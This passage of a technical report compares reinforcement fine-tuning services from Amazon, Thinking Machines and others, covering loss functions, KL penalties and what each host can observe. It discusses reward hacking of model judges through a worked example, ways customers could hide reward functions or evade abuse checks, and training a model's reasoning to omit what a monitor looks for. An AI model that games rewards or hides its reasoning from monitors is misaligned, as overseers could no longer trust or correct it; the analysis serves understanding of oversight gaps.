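Clipping still applies, but it limits only the size of each update. A run has 50 steps by default and can have up to 1,000. With the default clipping limit of 20 percent, 50 successive increases could multiply a token's probability by about 9,100.

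AWS's paid Nova Forge program goes further by giving subscribers checkpoints of Nova models from before Amazon finished training them, and tools for building their own safety guardrails (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Subscribers also get additional algorithms, can modify the training recipes and can use reward functions that run for longer than 15 minutes.

AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes an option called Bring Your Own Orchestration, in which the customer also manages each attempt. Amazon's training system sends a request to a small program in the customer's account, and that program puts the request in a queue. The customer's software picks it up, runs the exchange between the model and its tools, and calls the reward function. It returns the completed attempt through another queue, and Amazon's training system updates the weights. AWS suggests uses such as scoring molecules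 with chemistry software or training robots in a simulation.

The customer here controls nearly everything except the weight update. Customers of a training-primitive API direct that step too, using their own code. AWS gives the detailed documentation only to subscribers, so outsiders can't check which algorithms and KL settings Nova Forge offers.

| Amazon product | KL coefficient | Algorithm | Customer's own environment |
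|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Not available | GRPO | No |
| SageMaker serverless, single-turn | 0 to 0.1 | GRPO | No |
| SageMaker training jobs, Nova 2 Lite | Available; 0 in the sample | GRPO | No |
| SageMaker multi-turn | Not listed | Customer's choice from a list | Yes |
| Nova Forge | Not public | More options than standard jobs | Yes |

### What Amazon can learn about the reward

The Bedrock job request identifies a custom grader only by the address of a Lambda function, which is the sole field in AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* and can be up to 512 characters long. Someone who reviewed the request would see where the scores come from but not how the function calculates them.

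Lambda is also an Amazon service, so Amazon's machines hold the function's code. But AWS doesn't describe any step where Bedrock inspects it, and an inspection might reveal little, because the function could forward each answer to a private server outside Amazon and return the score. The code can also change during a run, because the address may point to the latest version of the function rather than a fixed one. With the ready-made judge for Nova models, Amazon receives the judge's instructions, which gives it about as much information as OpenAI had.

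Bedrock still has every prompt, answer and score, so Amazon could compare the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and infer what the customer is rewarding. If a grader for the Copernicus questions rewarded wrong labels, for example, its scores would conflict with any correct reference answers in the data. Because Bedrock has permission to call the function, Amazon could also send it test answers, such as the lone "{" that some judges accept as a solution, and see which ones it wrongly rewards. AWS doesn't mention doing either. A customer trying to avoid detection could also leave out the reference answers or write a function that recognizes test answers.

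Average scores are much less informative than the answers. If Bedrock's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 have practically the same effect on training as scores of 1 and 0. A customer could then change the model substantially while the average reward barely moved.

Honest mistakes in a reward function can also go unnoticed. In *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), a post republished by HKU SPACE, AWS warns customers that a slightly wrong reward can teach the wrong behavior "while every training curve looks healthy." Amazon would face the same problem if it monitored only those curves. If a model judges the outputs, AWS advises customers to check that it agrees with human evaluators at least as often as the humans agree with one another. As with OpenAI's service, the customer is mainly responsible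 for detecting reward hacking.

In multi-turn training, more of the process runs where Amazon can't observe it. SageMaker records the model's actions and the results that the customer's environment reports, but Amazon can't verify those results from the record alone. A tool that the model treats as a simulation could be connected to a real system, or the reverse.

### Privacy and abuse detection

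AWS promises to use training data only for the customer's own fine-tuning job. Its *Encryption of custom models* states that Bedrock doesn't store the training or validation data after the job finishes, give it to third parties or use it to train Amazon's base models. This protects customers, but if a fine-tuned model turned out to be harmful, AWS would need the customer's copy of the data to find out why.

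AWS also advertises that proprietary data never leaves its environment during training. This claim can only apply to Amazon's own handling, because a customer's Lambda function may send prompts and answers to an outside service.

AWS makes few firm commitments about detecting misuse. The November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says only that Bedrock "may use" automated systems to find violations of its terms. AWS employees generally have no access to customers' inputs and outputs. For some models, AWS keeps certain traffic, including all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for up to 30 days to check it for abuse. The list of these models includes none of the three that Bedrock customers can train by reinforcement, and AWS exempts gpt-oss-20B by name. If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer for information and can suspend access.

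AWS's April 2026 terms allowed it to check the use of fine-tuned models with its classifiers, programs that detect harmful content. They also mentioned automated tests that could cause a fine-tuning job to fail if the model's responses violated an outside developer's terms. The November version contains neither passage. AWS may have dropped these checks or just shortened its description. The November text also comes from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, where the rules could differ.

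For either version, AWS doesn't describe a check of the reward function or a set of harm categories like the 13 that OpenAI tested before releasing a model. Bedrock validates the training file automatically, but AWS doesn't say whether this validation covers harmful content or only formatting errors.

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of Nova Forge models without human review. SageMaker doesn't store the text, but AWS uses the classifiers' results to look for repeated violations. These checks apply once the customer deploys the model, so they could catch harmful output that training has already made more likely.

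### Where the trained weights stay

Bedrock customers use their trained models on Amazon's platform and don't receive the weights, which AWS keeps in storage it controls. SageMaker also saves trained Nova checkpoints in storage it manages, from which customers can evaluate or deploy them. Amazon can therefore withdraw a Nova model after training, even if it never saw the reward code used to train it. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* also says that customers can't log in to the main training machine, for security reasons.

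Customers can also restrict access by encrypting a Bedrock model with their own key and later revoking Bedrock's permission to use that key. Bedrock can then no longer open the model, so the customer can't run it there and AWS would lose the ability to test it.

Keeping the trained weights gives Amazon less control when the base model is public. A customer who has trained gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3 32B on Bedrock already has the prompts and the reward function, so they can download the original model and repeat the training elsewhere. AWS is moving further toward public models. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that AWS launched an open-weight model at its annual conference.

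## Tinker: the customer writes the training loop

Thinking Machines sells Tinker to customers who want to write the reward loop themselves. The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer without graphics processors (GPUs) and calls Thinking Machines' servers whenever it needs to generate text from the model or update its weights. The servers carry out one operation at a time, in whatever order the program requests, whereas OpenAI and Amazon took instructions for a whole training job and ran it.

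### The four calls

A diagram in Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) summarizes the service as four calls. The company's API reference page, *TrainingClient*, describes the three that concern training. In the table, a log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token.

| Call | What the customer's program sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `sample` | A prompt as tokens, the number of answers wanted, and settings such as the maximum length | The answers as tokens, with the log-probability of each token |
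| `forward_backward` | Training examples and the name of a loss | The current log-probability of each token, and the total loss |
| `optim_step` | The learning rate and other optimizer settings | Confirmation of the update |
| `save_state` | A name for the checkpoint | The checkpoint's address in Tinker's storage |

The second call starts with a forward pass, in which the model computes the probability of each token in the examples. In the backward pass that follows, Tinker computes the gradient, which shows how to change each trainable weight to reduce the loss. Tinker adds the gradient to a running total on its servers, and the weights don't change until `optim_step` uses that total to update them. A customer can therefore combine gradients from several batches into one update.

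After an update, the program also has to ask for a sampler with the new weights, or it will keep generating answers from the old ones. One step of reinforcement learning then looks roughly like this:

```
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()  # Tinker: load current weights
data = []
for prompt in batch:
    answers = sampler.sample(prompt, num_samples=8)       # Tinker: write 8 answers
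    rewards = [grade(prompt, a) for a in answers]         # customer: any scoring code
    baseline = mean(rewards)                              # customer: group average
    for a, r in zip(answers, rewards):
        data.append(example(prompt, a, advantage=r - baseline))  # customer: attach numbers
trainer.forward_backward(data, "importance_sampling")     # Tinker: compute gradients
trainer.optim_step(learning_rate=1e-5)                    # Tinker: change the weights
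trainer.save_state("step-1")                              # Tinker: store a checkpoint
```

This is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. To switch to another baseline, the customer changes one line.

### The reward stays on the customer's computer

The customer has full control of the `grade` function. It could run a test suite, query a private database, use another company's model as a judge or wait for a person's rating. The customer's program then calculates the advantages and sends them to Thinking Machines, which receives neither the function nor the reward it returns.

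Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains that each training example contains a sequence of tokens and the numbers that the loss needs. For the main reinforcement losses, those are the token to predict at each position, its log-probability when the sampler produced it, and an advantage. The server rejects an example with any other field, so the customer has no field for the correct answer or a reason for the score.

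Thinking Machines does receive the text. Prompts and answers are sent as token numbers, which anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn back into words. If the model uses tools, their results are sent too once the customer's program adds them to the model's input. The anniversary post's promise that "Your data and training loop stay under your control" refers to who makes the decisions, not where the data go.

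Thinking Machines could infer what the customer is rewarding by comparing answers with high and low advantages, much as Amazon could with the scores that Bedrock receives. Advantages are harder to interpret than scores. If the rewards are all 0 or 1, advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 show that one answer in four succeeded. But a customer can rescale the rewards, add bonuses or give different tokens in the same answer different advantages, and the server receives only the final advantages.

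Customers can also train the model's reasoning directly, which was not possible with OpenAI's graders. Tinker's models are mostly open-weight, and the sampler returns the chain-of-thought tokens along with the answer. A customer's grader can score those tokens, so training could teach the model to leave out of its reasoning whatever a monitor would look for.

The name of the loss doesn't reliably show what kind of training the customer is doing either. Each example is self-contained, so the server doesn't need to match it to an earlier call to `sample`. A customer could write the answers by hand, give every token an advantage of 1 and supply the model's current log-probabilities. The first update would then be the same as in supervised fine-tuning, even though the customer requested a reinforcement loss. A provider that screened only supervised jobs for harmful examples would miss any submitted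 this way.

Thinking Machines could still stop a run by refusing any single call, because the training loop can't advance without the company's servers.

### The built-in losses

In November 2025, Tinker had three built-in losses, and a year later it had seven:

| Loss | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Makes the tokens of example answers more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning |
| Importance sampling | Applies the policy gradient, with a correction for differences between the sampler and the model in training |
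| PPO | Does the same, but stops pushing a token once its probability has moved far enough |
| CISPO | Keeps learning from such tokens but caps how much each one counts |
| DRO | Charges a penalty that grows with the square of the drift from the sampler |
| GSPO | Applies the limit to each answer as a whole, not to each token |
| StableReinforce | Keeps training stable when the sampler and the trainer disagree; still in an early test version |

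The correction in importance sampling is necessary because the model that wrote an answer is rarely quite identical to the model that learns from it. The customer may be training on answers from a few updates ago. Even without such a delay, the sampling and training software can produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Let p be a token's probability under the model in training and q its probability under the sampler. Then:

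ratio = p / q

importance-sampling loss = − sum over tokens of [ ratio × advantage ]

If the trained model assigns a token twice the probability that the sampler did, that token counts double, because the sampler produced it only half as often as the trained model would have. Without the correction, the average would reflect the older model.

A very large ratio can make an update erratic, so PPO adds a limit:

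PPO loss = − sum over tokens of min[ ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage ]

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has reached 1.3, the smaller of the two terms is 1.2 times the advantage. That is a constant, so making the token more likely doesn't increase the objective, and the token's gradient is zero. The same happens for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the limit doesn't apply and training can still correct it.

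In the earlier version of Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, both limits were fixed, but customers can now set their own. The code sample on Thinking Machines' *PPO* page uses 0.9 and 1.1. Thinking Machines' example code makes one update per batch of fresh answers by default, which keeps the ratio close to 1, so PPO behaves almost exactly like importance sampling. The limits matter when customers make several updates from the same answers.

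CISPO multiplies each token's log-probability by its advantage and by the clipped ratio, which it treats as a fixed weight, so clipping doesn't make any token's gradient vanish. By default the weight ranges from 0 to 4. Thinking Machines' *CISPO* advises against raising the minimum when the answers come from an outdated sampler. A higher minimum would leave too much influence to tokens that the model has already moved away from. This can push the trained model further from the sampler, which puts more tokens outside the limits and increases the error.

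DRO subtracts ½β(log ratio)² for each token, where the customer chooses β (Thinking Machines' *DRO* uses 0.05 in its example). This term resembles a KL penalty and penalizes drift from the model that produced the answers. In an ordinary run, the customer keeps replacing that model with a newer one, so the term, like PPO's limit, restrains each update rather than the total drift.

All these losses sum over tokens without dividing by the answer's length, so long answers have more influence. A customer can offset this by scaling down the advantages of long answers before sending them. Customers can make many other changes to the algorithm by adjusting the advantages in the same way, so a short list of losses supports many methods.

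### Custom losses without customer code on the server

Some methods need a loss that no choice of advantages can reproduce in a single pass. For example, direct preference optimization computes its loss from the log-probabilities of a better and a worse answer together. Letting customers upload their own loss functions would require the host to run untrusted code on machines that hold model weights and other customers' adapters.

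Tinker avoids this by splitting the calculation. The loss depends on the model's weights only through the log-probabilities, so the chain rule of calculus gives:

gradient of loss = sum over tokens of [ (∂loss / ∂log p) × ∇ log p ]

The first factor measures how much the loss would change if one token's log-probability changed. Calculating it requires the customer's formula but not the weights. The second factor requires the weights but not the formula. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how the two computers divide the work:

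1. The customer's program sends the examples, and Tinker runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability of each token.
2. The customer's computer calculates the loss and its derivative for every token.
3. The program sends these derivatives to Tinker.
4. Tinker runs another forward pass and a backward pass, multiplying each token's log-probability by its derivative. This produces the exact gradient of the customer's loss.

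The additional forward pass requires 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss. The call can take up to three times as long because of how Tinker schedules operations. The cost may also increase by more than the computation does. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists forward-only passes at the full training price, so a customer could pay for the same tokens twice.

A custom loss receives only the examples and the log-probabilities of chosen tokens. Customers can restrict a multiple-choice question to the four answer letters and train on their relative probabilities, as one of Thinking Machines' examples does. They can't use a custom loss to reward or penalize patterns in the model's internal activations, because those never leave the server.

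To a provider monitoring training, a custom loss looks much like a built-in one. Thinking Machines receives text and one number per token, the derivative of the loss. If the derivative is negative, training will raise that token's probability, and if it is positive, training will lower it. Thinking Machines could therefore see which passages the customer is encouraging, but the formula used to select them stays on the customer's computer.

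### Where a KL penalty enters

Thinking Machines publishes a library of example programs, the *Tinker Cookbook*, which most customers can adapt instead of starting from nothing. The KL penalty is part of this library and so runs on the customer's side. A function called `incorporate_kl_penalty` changes the advantages before the program sends them. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* gives the rule:

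adjusted advantage = advantage + β × (average KL − KL of this token)

Tokens that have drifted further than average from the reference model lose some advantage, and those that have drifted less gain some. The customer also chooses the reference model, which can be the original base model or any saved checkpoint, including one the customer has already trained.

The penalty is off by default (β = 0), so customers who copy the defaults train without it. The tutorial warns that this can lead to reward hacking, loss of general abilities and repetitive output. It suggests starting with a β of 0.05, which it calls moderate, and says that 0.1 or more may slow the growth of the reward.

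Another recipe in the same library, documented in Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.distillation.train_on_policy.Config*, sets the KL coefficient to 1.0. This recipe is for distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher serves as the reference model, so the student learns mainly from the penalty. One therefore needs to know the reference model to tell whether a large KL coefficient is a sign of caution.

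The server's importance-sampling and PPO losses contain no KL term. DeepSeek's original GRPO had a KL penalty in its loss, but Thinking Machines recommends putting the penalty in the reward, citing two later papers that found the original form mathematically inconsistent. Thinking Machines therefore can't read the penalty's coefficient, β, from a training request. Requests to Tinker for the reference model's probabilities might suggest that the customer is using a penalty, but each advantage the customer's program then sends already combines reward and penalty in one number.

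The library also records a second KL figure, which customers could easily mistake for the first. This one compares the trained model with the sampler, not with the reference model, and helps check the run for numerical problems. Thinking Machines writes that, in its experience, training is stable while this figure stays below 0.01.

### What Tinker still decides

Customers can train only the models on Tinker's list. In November 2026, the list ran from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion. A million training tokens cost about 40 cents on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and $32 on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

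Thinking Machines also retires models. On June 12, 2026, it retired 19, including every Llama model it offered. Customers can't train or run a retired model on Tinker, so they face some of the same disruption as OpenAI's customers. Unlike OpenAI's customers, they can download their trained weights and continue elsewhere.

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. In November 2025, Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* gave a default rank of 32 and a maximum of 128, and listed image input and full fine-tuning as features the company expected to add. Image input arrived the following month. A year later, customers still started every run with a command that creates a LoRA adapter. This limit probably matters little for reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. The company also found that LoRA does significantly worse on large supervised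 datasets.

Customers also have little choice of optimizer. At first, they could adjust the settings of Adam, a standard optimizer, but could not replace it. By November 2026, Thinking Machines had announced a second one, Dimuon, in *What's new*. In the company's tests, Dimuon needed fewer steps than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in supervised fine-tuning and did about equally well in reinforcement learning. It needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times larger, and customers must choose between the two optimizers before training starts. They can use their own loss but not their own update rule, because `optim_step` accepts only settings.

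Thinking Machines also controls the hardware and its schedule. It assigns each run to a pool of machines that works in fixed rounds called clock cycles, which last about ten seconds according to Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*. In each cycle, the pool computes gradients and updates for several LoRA adapters, often from different customers, on top of the same base model. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* compares the pool to one large training run that many users share. Sharing keeps the expensive machines busy even if a single customer sends small batches or takes a long time to compute rewards.

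Customers notice the schedule mainly when their code is slow to request the next operation. If a program waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it requests `optim_step`, one training step takes three cycles, or about half a minute. If it sends both requests together, the step takes one cycle and produces the same results. A small batch takes as long as a large one, although the customer pays only for the computation used.

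### From launch to the first anniversary

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025 as a private beta, with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. InfoQ (2025) reported that its commands were lower-level than those of existing training libraries, and that users could combine them into new methods without managing the machines. Ignacio de Gregorio, a commentator it quoted, thought companies would welcome Tinker because it handled distributed training, "the most anti-enterprise part" of the work. The first users, however, were mostly AI researchers who already knew how to train models and wanted to avoid running their own GPUs.

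On December 12, 2025, Thinking Machines ended the waiting list for Tinker and opened the service to everyone (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also added image input, a sampling interface compatible with OpenAI's, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model that was then the largest on Tinker. Thinking Machines retired that model and others six months later.

In July 2026, the company added Inkling, a model it had developed itself, and with it support for audio. By the anniversary in October, it had added more than 20 models since launch:

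- Qwen models from Alibaba
- Nemotron models from Nvidia
- Kimi models from Moonshot
- GLM models from Z.ai
- DeepSeek models
- OpenAI's gpt-oss models
- its own Inkling models

Some models became available on Tinker the day they were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small, the company's newest model, followed in November.

Tinker's customers have also changed, and Thinking Machines reports that demand from businesses has led it to focus on speed, security and running finished models. It introduced separate projects with their own access rights, audit logs and private network connections, and it twice moved the whole service to newer GPUs without interrupting training. It also says that business customers have trained models that outperform leading general-purpose models on their particular tasks. The company has an obvious interest in reporting successes, and its examples come from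 results that customers chose to publish.

Customers who control the loop can use a new training method without waiting for the provider to build it in, as they would have to on a managed service. Tinker's example library includes a recipe for self-distillation fine-tuning, which customers can run and modify. Researchers at MIT developed this method, in which a model learns from its own responses with the help of expert demonstrations. In results that Thinking Machines published, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at using tools from 42.9 to 70.6 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

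### Rival services and compatible servers

Other companies have adopted the same set of calls. Baseten's Loops arranges training examples the same way and uses most of the same loss names as Tinker. It adds several losses, including built-in direct preference optimization, but doesn't offer every loss for every model. For example, customers can't use cross-entropy with the long-context configuration of GLM 5.3, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning isn't available there under its usual name.

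Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, sells both a managed service and a low-level training API. Its Training API uses the data types from Tinker's Python package and handles custom losses as Tinker does. The loss function runs on the customer's computer, which exchanges log-probabilities and derivatives with the service. One set of machines trains the model while another generates the answers, and the customer's program controls when the second set loads new weights.

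In Fireworks' managed service, customers instead pick one of three methods:

| Method | Limits on the probability ratio | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (default) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
| GSPO-token | 0.9997 to 1.0004, for the answer as a whole | None |

Fireworks' managed customers can turn the penalty off by choosing another method. The default is one-fiftieth of the starting value Thinking Machines suggests, although the two companies' code may not apply the penalty in quite the same way. In its advice on training metrics, Fireworks recommends watching the drift from the reference model and treats a sudden jump as a possible sign of reward hacking. Its example code does not always display this drift, so some customers would have to add it.

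These similarities make it easier to change hosts. A customer with a working Tinker program can keep the grader and most of the loop, and mainly has to change the connection, the model names and any losses the new host doesn't support. If one company refused a training run, the customer could take much the same program to another.

The customer can also run the training server instead of relying on a host. Together AI, another company that sells access to open-weight models, publishes xorl, a training server that accepts commands over a network. Together AI's *API Reference* lists `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and several commands that exist only for compatibility with Tinker's software. As with Tinker, the customer's program controls each step. It can choose among losses for supervised training, PPO and importance sampling. Separate servers generate the answers, and xorl sends them the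 new weights after an update.

Unlike Tinker, xorl can train all of a model's weights as well as LoRA adapters. Twinkle, a training framework, also accepts programs written for Tinker. The example in Twinkle's *Tinker Client* connects to a different server address, converts its data and then makes the usual Tinker calls.

Running such a server requires enough GPUs for the chosen model and someone to maintain them, and Tinker was meant to remove both needs. An organization with the GPUs and staff can train an open-weight model with the same loop and keep the prompts, answers, advantages and weights on its own machines. No outside provider then receives the data or can stop the run.

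## One task trained through both kinds of interface

The security questionnaire about the fictional company Copernicus in OpenAI's guide works as an example for both designs. A customer could train a model on it through OpenAI's service until o4-mini was shut down, and can still train an open-weight model on it through Tinker. The question, company policy and grading rule below come from OpenAI. The four answers, their scores and their probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

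### Four answers to one question

The question is "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The correct label is "yes", because the policy mentions a team that handles incidents. Suppose the model gives these four answers:

| Answer | Label | Explanation | Label score | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | Yes | A dedicated security team follows strict protocols for handling incidents. | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
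| B (vague) | Yes | Copernicus has people who deal with security. | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C (wrong) | No | The policy does not mention a security team. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (false but convincing) | Yes | Under section 7 of the policy, a team certified to ISO 27001 handles all incidents. | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The reward is 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × judge's score. D's explanation is false, since the policy has no numbered sections and never mentions ISO 27001, a security standard. Under OpenAI's criteria, an explanation that invents policy details should score 0, but in this example the judge mistakenly gives D's explanation credit.

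The average reward is 0.6875. Subtracting it gives these advantages:

- A: +0.3125
- B: +0.0625
- C: −0.6875
- D: +0.3125

Training therefore encourages the false explanation as much as the good one. If the judge had given D's explanation 0, D's reward would have been 0.5 and its advantage −0.0625, so training would have slightly discouraged it. The advantage of A, the good answer, would have been +0.4375, so the judge's mistake also reduces A's advantage by more than a quarter.

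OpenAI's sample gradings are more lenient than its criteria. One sample answer gets 0.5 even though it claims that Copernicus encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention. A judge that followed this precedent would give D a total reward of 0.75, still above the group's average.

Real judges make similar mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that judges without a reference answer score how plausible an answer looks, not whether it is correct. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers that a model had learned to produce. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, but a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted 1.2 percent.

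The Copernicus judge should be harder to fool because its instructions contain the policy, a reference explanation and sample gradings. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found judges easy to exploit on grade-school math, but it tested them without sample gradings. However, the Copernicus judge can't answer the question itself before grading, because its instructions don't include the question. A customer who wanted this safeguard would have to add the question to the instructions.

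### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty depends on each answer's log-ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.5 for A, B and C, and 2.0 for D. Training has made D about 7.4 times as likely as it was originally, and A, B and C each about 1.6 times as likely.

The example applies the rule from Thinking Machines once to each whole answer, adding β × (average log-ratio − the answer's log-ratio) to that answer's advantage.

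The average log-ratio is 0.875, so A, B and C each gain 0.375β and D loses 1.125β:

| Answer | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | +0.3125 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| B (vague) | +0.0625 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| C (wrong) | −0.6875 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| D (false but convincing) | +0.3125 | +0.20 | −0.25 |

At β = 0.1, training still encourages D, but less than it encourages A. At β = 0.5 it discourages D, and the switch happens at a β of about 0.28. The penalty depends only on how much more likely D has become, so it has this effect even though nobody has noticed that D is false.

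As a side effect, it makes training discourage C, the wrong answer, less. The adjustments add up to zero, so whatever D loses goes to the other three answers, including C.

The same β could have a much weaker effect in an actual Tinker run, because Thinking Machines' code applies the penalty to each token separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is usually spread over the tokens even though the score applies to the whole answer. Suppose each of the four answers has 20 tokens, so the average log-ratio is about 0.044 per token. If D's drift is spread evenly, each of its tokens has a log-ratio of 0.1. At β = 0.5, those tokens keep an advantage of +0.28, compared with +0.32 for A's, so training still encourages the false answer.

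The drift could instead come from two tokens, perhaps in the name of the standard, each with a log-ratio of 1.0. Those two would get −0.17 each and the other 18 would get +0.33 each, so training would discourage the words that make up the trick and encourage the rest of the answer.

### Why a familiar trick escapes the penalty

The penalty lowers D's advantage only because the original model rarely produced answers like D. Suppose the original model had often cited section numbers and certificates, so that D's log-ratio was 0.5 like the others. All four log-ratios would equal the average, the penalty would change nothing, and D's advantage would be +0.3125 at every β. If D's log-ratio were only 0.1, a β of 0.5 would give D, the false answer, an advantage of +0.46 and A, the good one, only +0.26.

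A common trick can't have a large log-ratio, because its share of the answers can't exceed 100 percent. If 40 percent of the original model's answers use it, training can make it at most 2.5 times as common, which is a log-ratio of about 0.92. For a trick that the original model uses once in 10,000 answers, the limit is about 9.2.

Models also find common tricks more easily during training. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of a judge's errors a model exploits first. They estimated that if a fake answer made up 4 percent of the model's output and the judge accepted it 10 percent of the time, it would earn about one reward per training step, or 300 over the whole run. In their main experiment, the model had exploited a judge after roughly that many rewards. The first trick a model finds may therefore be one that the penalty barely restrains.

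Even a rare trick doesn't disappear if the judge keeps giving it full marks. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, compares the probabilities of any two outputs after ideal training with a KL penalty. For A and D, the formula is:

probability of A / probability of D = (reference probability of A / reference probability of D) × exp[(reward of A − reward of D) / β]

A and D both have a reward of 1.0, so the exponential factor is 1 at every β. Ideal training would keep the ratio of A to D the same as in the original model. In the worked example, β = 0.5 pushes D down because D has grown faster than A. Once both have grown by the same factor, they get equal advantages again.

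A high β also weakens the preference the customer wants the model to learn. The reward for A, the good answer, is 0.25 higher than the reward for B, the vague one. Ideal training would multiply the original model's ratio of A's probability to B's by about 12 at β = 0.1, but by only about 1.6 at β = 0.5.

The penalty therefore helps only if the original model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would produce, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward hacking was similar with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1.

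### The step in a managed job

On OpenAI's service, the customer made nearly all the decisions in the job request. The Copernicus request set only one hyperparameter, medium reasoning effort.

OpenAI's platform then generated the answers, compared the labels with the reference, sent the explanations to GPT-4o and combined the scores. It calculated the advantages, with or without a KL penalty, and updated the weights.

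OpenAI asked the judge to return a list of reasoning steps along with its score. In the guide's sample log, which comes from a different job, the judge wrote about 139 tokens per answer. For an answer like D, OpenAI's machines would have held the false explanation, the policy that contradicts it and the judge's reasons for giving the answer full marks.

The customer received less information. For training answers, OpenAI reported each grader's average score, which for these four answers would be 0.75 for the labels and 0.625 for the explanations. The customer could read individual answers and grader results only from the validation runs. If answers like D became more common during training, the average explanation score would rise, and this would look like progress.

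Microsoft tells customers of its Azure version that the model may be reward hacking if the training and validation rewards diverge. This check would miss D if the trick also worked on the validation questions, because the same judge scores both sets.

A customer who noticed the problem could rewrite the judge's instructions for a new job. They could also add a Python grader that gives 0 to any explanation naming a standard absent from the policy, but they could not raise β.

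### The same step through primitives

On Tinker, the customer's program carries out the step in this order:

1. It sends the question as tokens and requests four answers. Tinker returns their tokens and log-probabilities.
2. It extracts the label and explanation from each answer. The customer decides what reward to give an answer in the wrong format.
3. It compares each label with "yes" and sends each explanation to a judge, along with the policy.
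4. It calculates the four rewards and subtracts their average, 0.6875.
5. If the customer wants a KL penalty, it requests the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model and adjusts the advantages.
6. It sends the question and answers back to Tinker with an advantage for each token. The question's tokens get 0, so the model learns only from the answers.
7. It asks Tinker to update the weights.

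A customer who spots D between steps 4 and 6 can stop the model from learning it. The program could change D's reward, leave D out of the batch or use a higher β from then on. On OpenAI's service, a customer could pause the whole job but could not correct an individual score.

The customer also has to find settings that work. Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* runs a similar loop on grade-school math problems, with 16 problems per step and eight answers to each. In each of the 10 steps, the program discarded at least half of the problems because all eight answers received the same score. The average reward barely rose, from 0.070 in the first step to 0.078 in the last. An older Thinking Machines example reached about 63 percent accuracy after 15 steps with the same model and problem set, so the poor result probably reflects the tutorial's settings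 or its short run.

The choice of judge determines who receives the Copernicus policy. If the customer runs the judge on their own machines, the policy stays there. If they use another company's model, that company receives the policy and the explanations. If they use a model hosted on Tinker, as Thinking Machines' documentation shows how to do, Thinking Machines receives the policy and the grading instructions as part of an ordinary prompt.

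### Who decides and who sees each item

The table compares OpenAI's managed service, as it worked while o4-mini was available, with Tinker. "Host" means OpenAI or Thinking Machines.

| Item | OpenAI: who decides | OpenAI: who sees it | Tinker: who decides | Tinker: who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Customer | Both | Customer | Both |
| Answers | Model, with the host's sampling settings | Host sees all; customer sees validation answers without the reasoning | Model, with the customer's sampling settings | Both |
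| Grading rule | Customer, from the host's grader types | Both | Customer | Customer; also the host if the judge runs on Tinker |
| Scores | Customer's grader, run by the host | Host sees all; customer sees averages and validation scores | Customer's code | Customer |
| Advantages | Host | Host | Customer | Both |
| β | Host, if it uses a penalty | Host | Customer | Customer |
| Weights | Host's algorithm, guided by the customer's grader | Host | Customer's loop, within the host's LoRA and optimizer options | Host; customer can download them |

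The entries for OpenAI don't apply to every managed service. On Amazon's service, the reward code can run in the customer's own account, so Amazon sees the scores but not necessarily the rule behind them. Microsoft is testing a similar option for Azure, an endpoint grader that requests each score from a remote address.

Microsoft has also expanded Azure's other graders since July 2025, when the Copernicus grader could not run there. Its later documentation includes Python graders and a grader that combines several others. It still lists the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI's example uses as a judge, so the Copernicus grader should now work on Azure without changes. It also lists GPT-5 as a second model for reinforcement fine-tuning, but only in private preview.

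### What the host could infer without the grading rule

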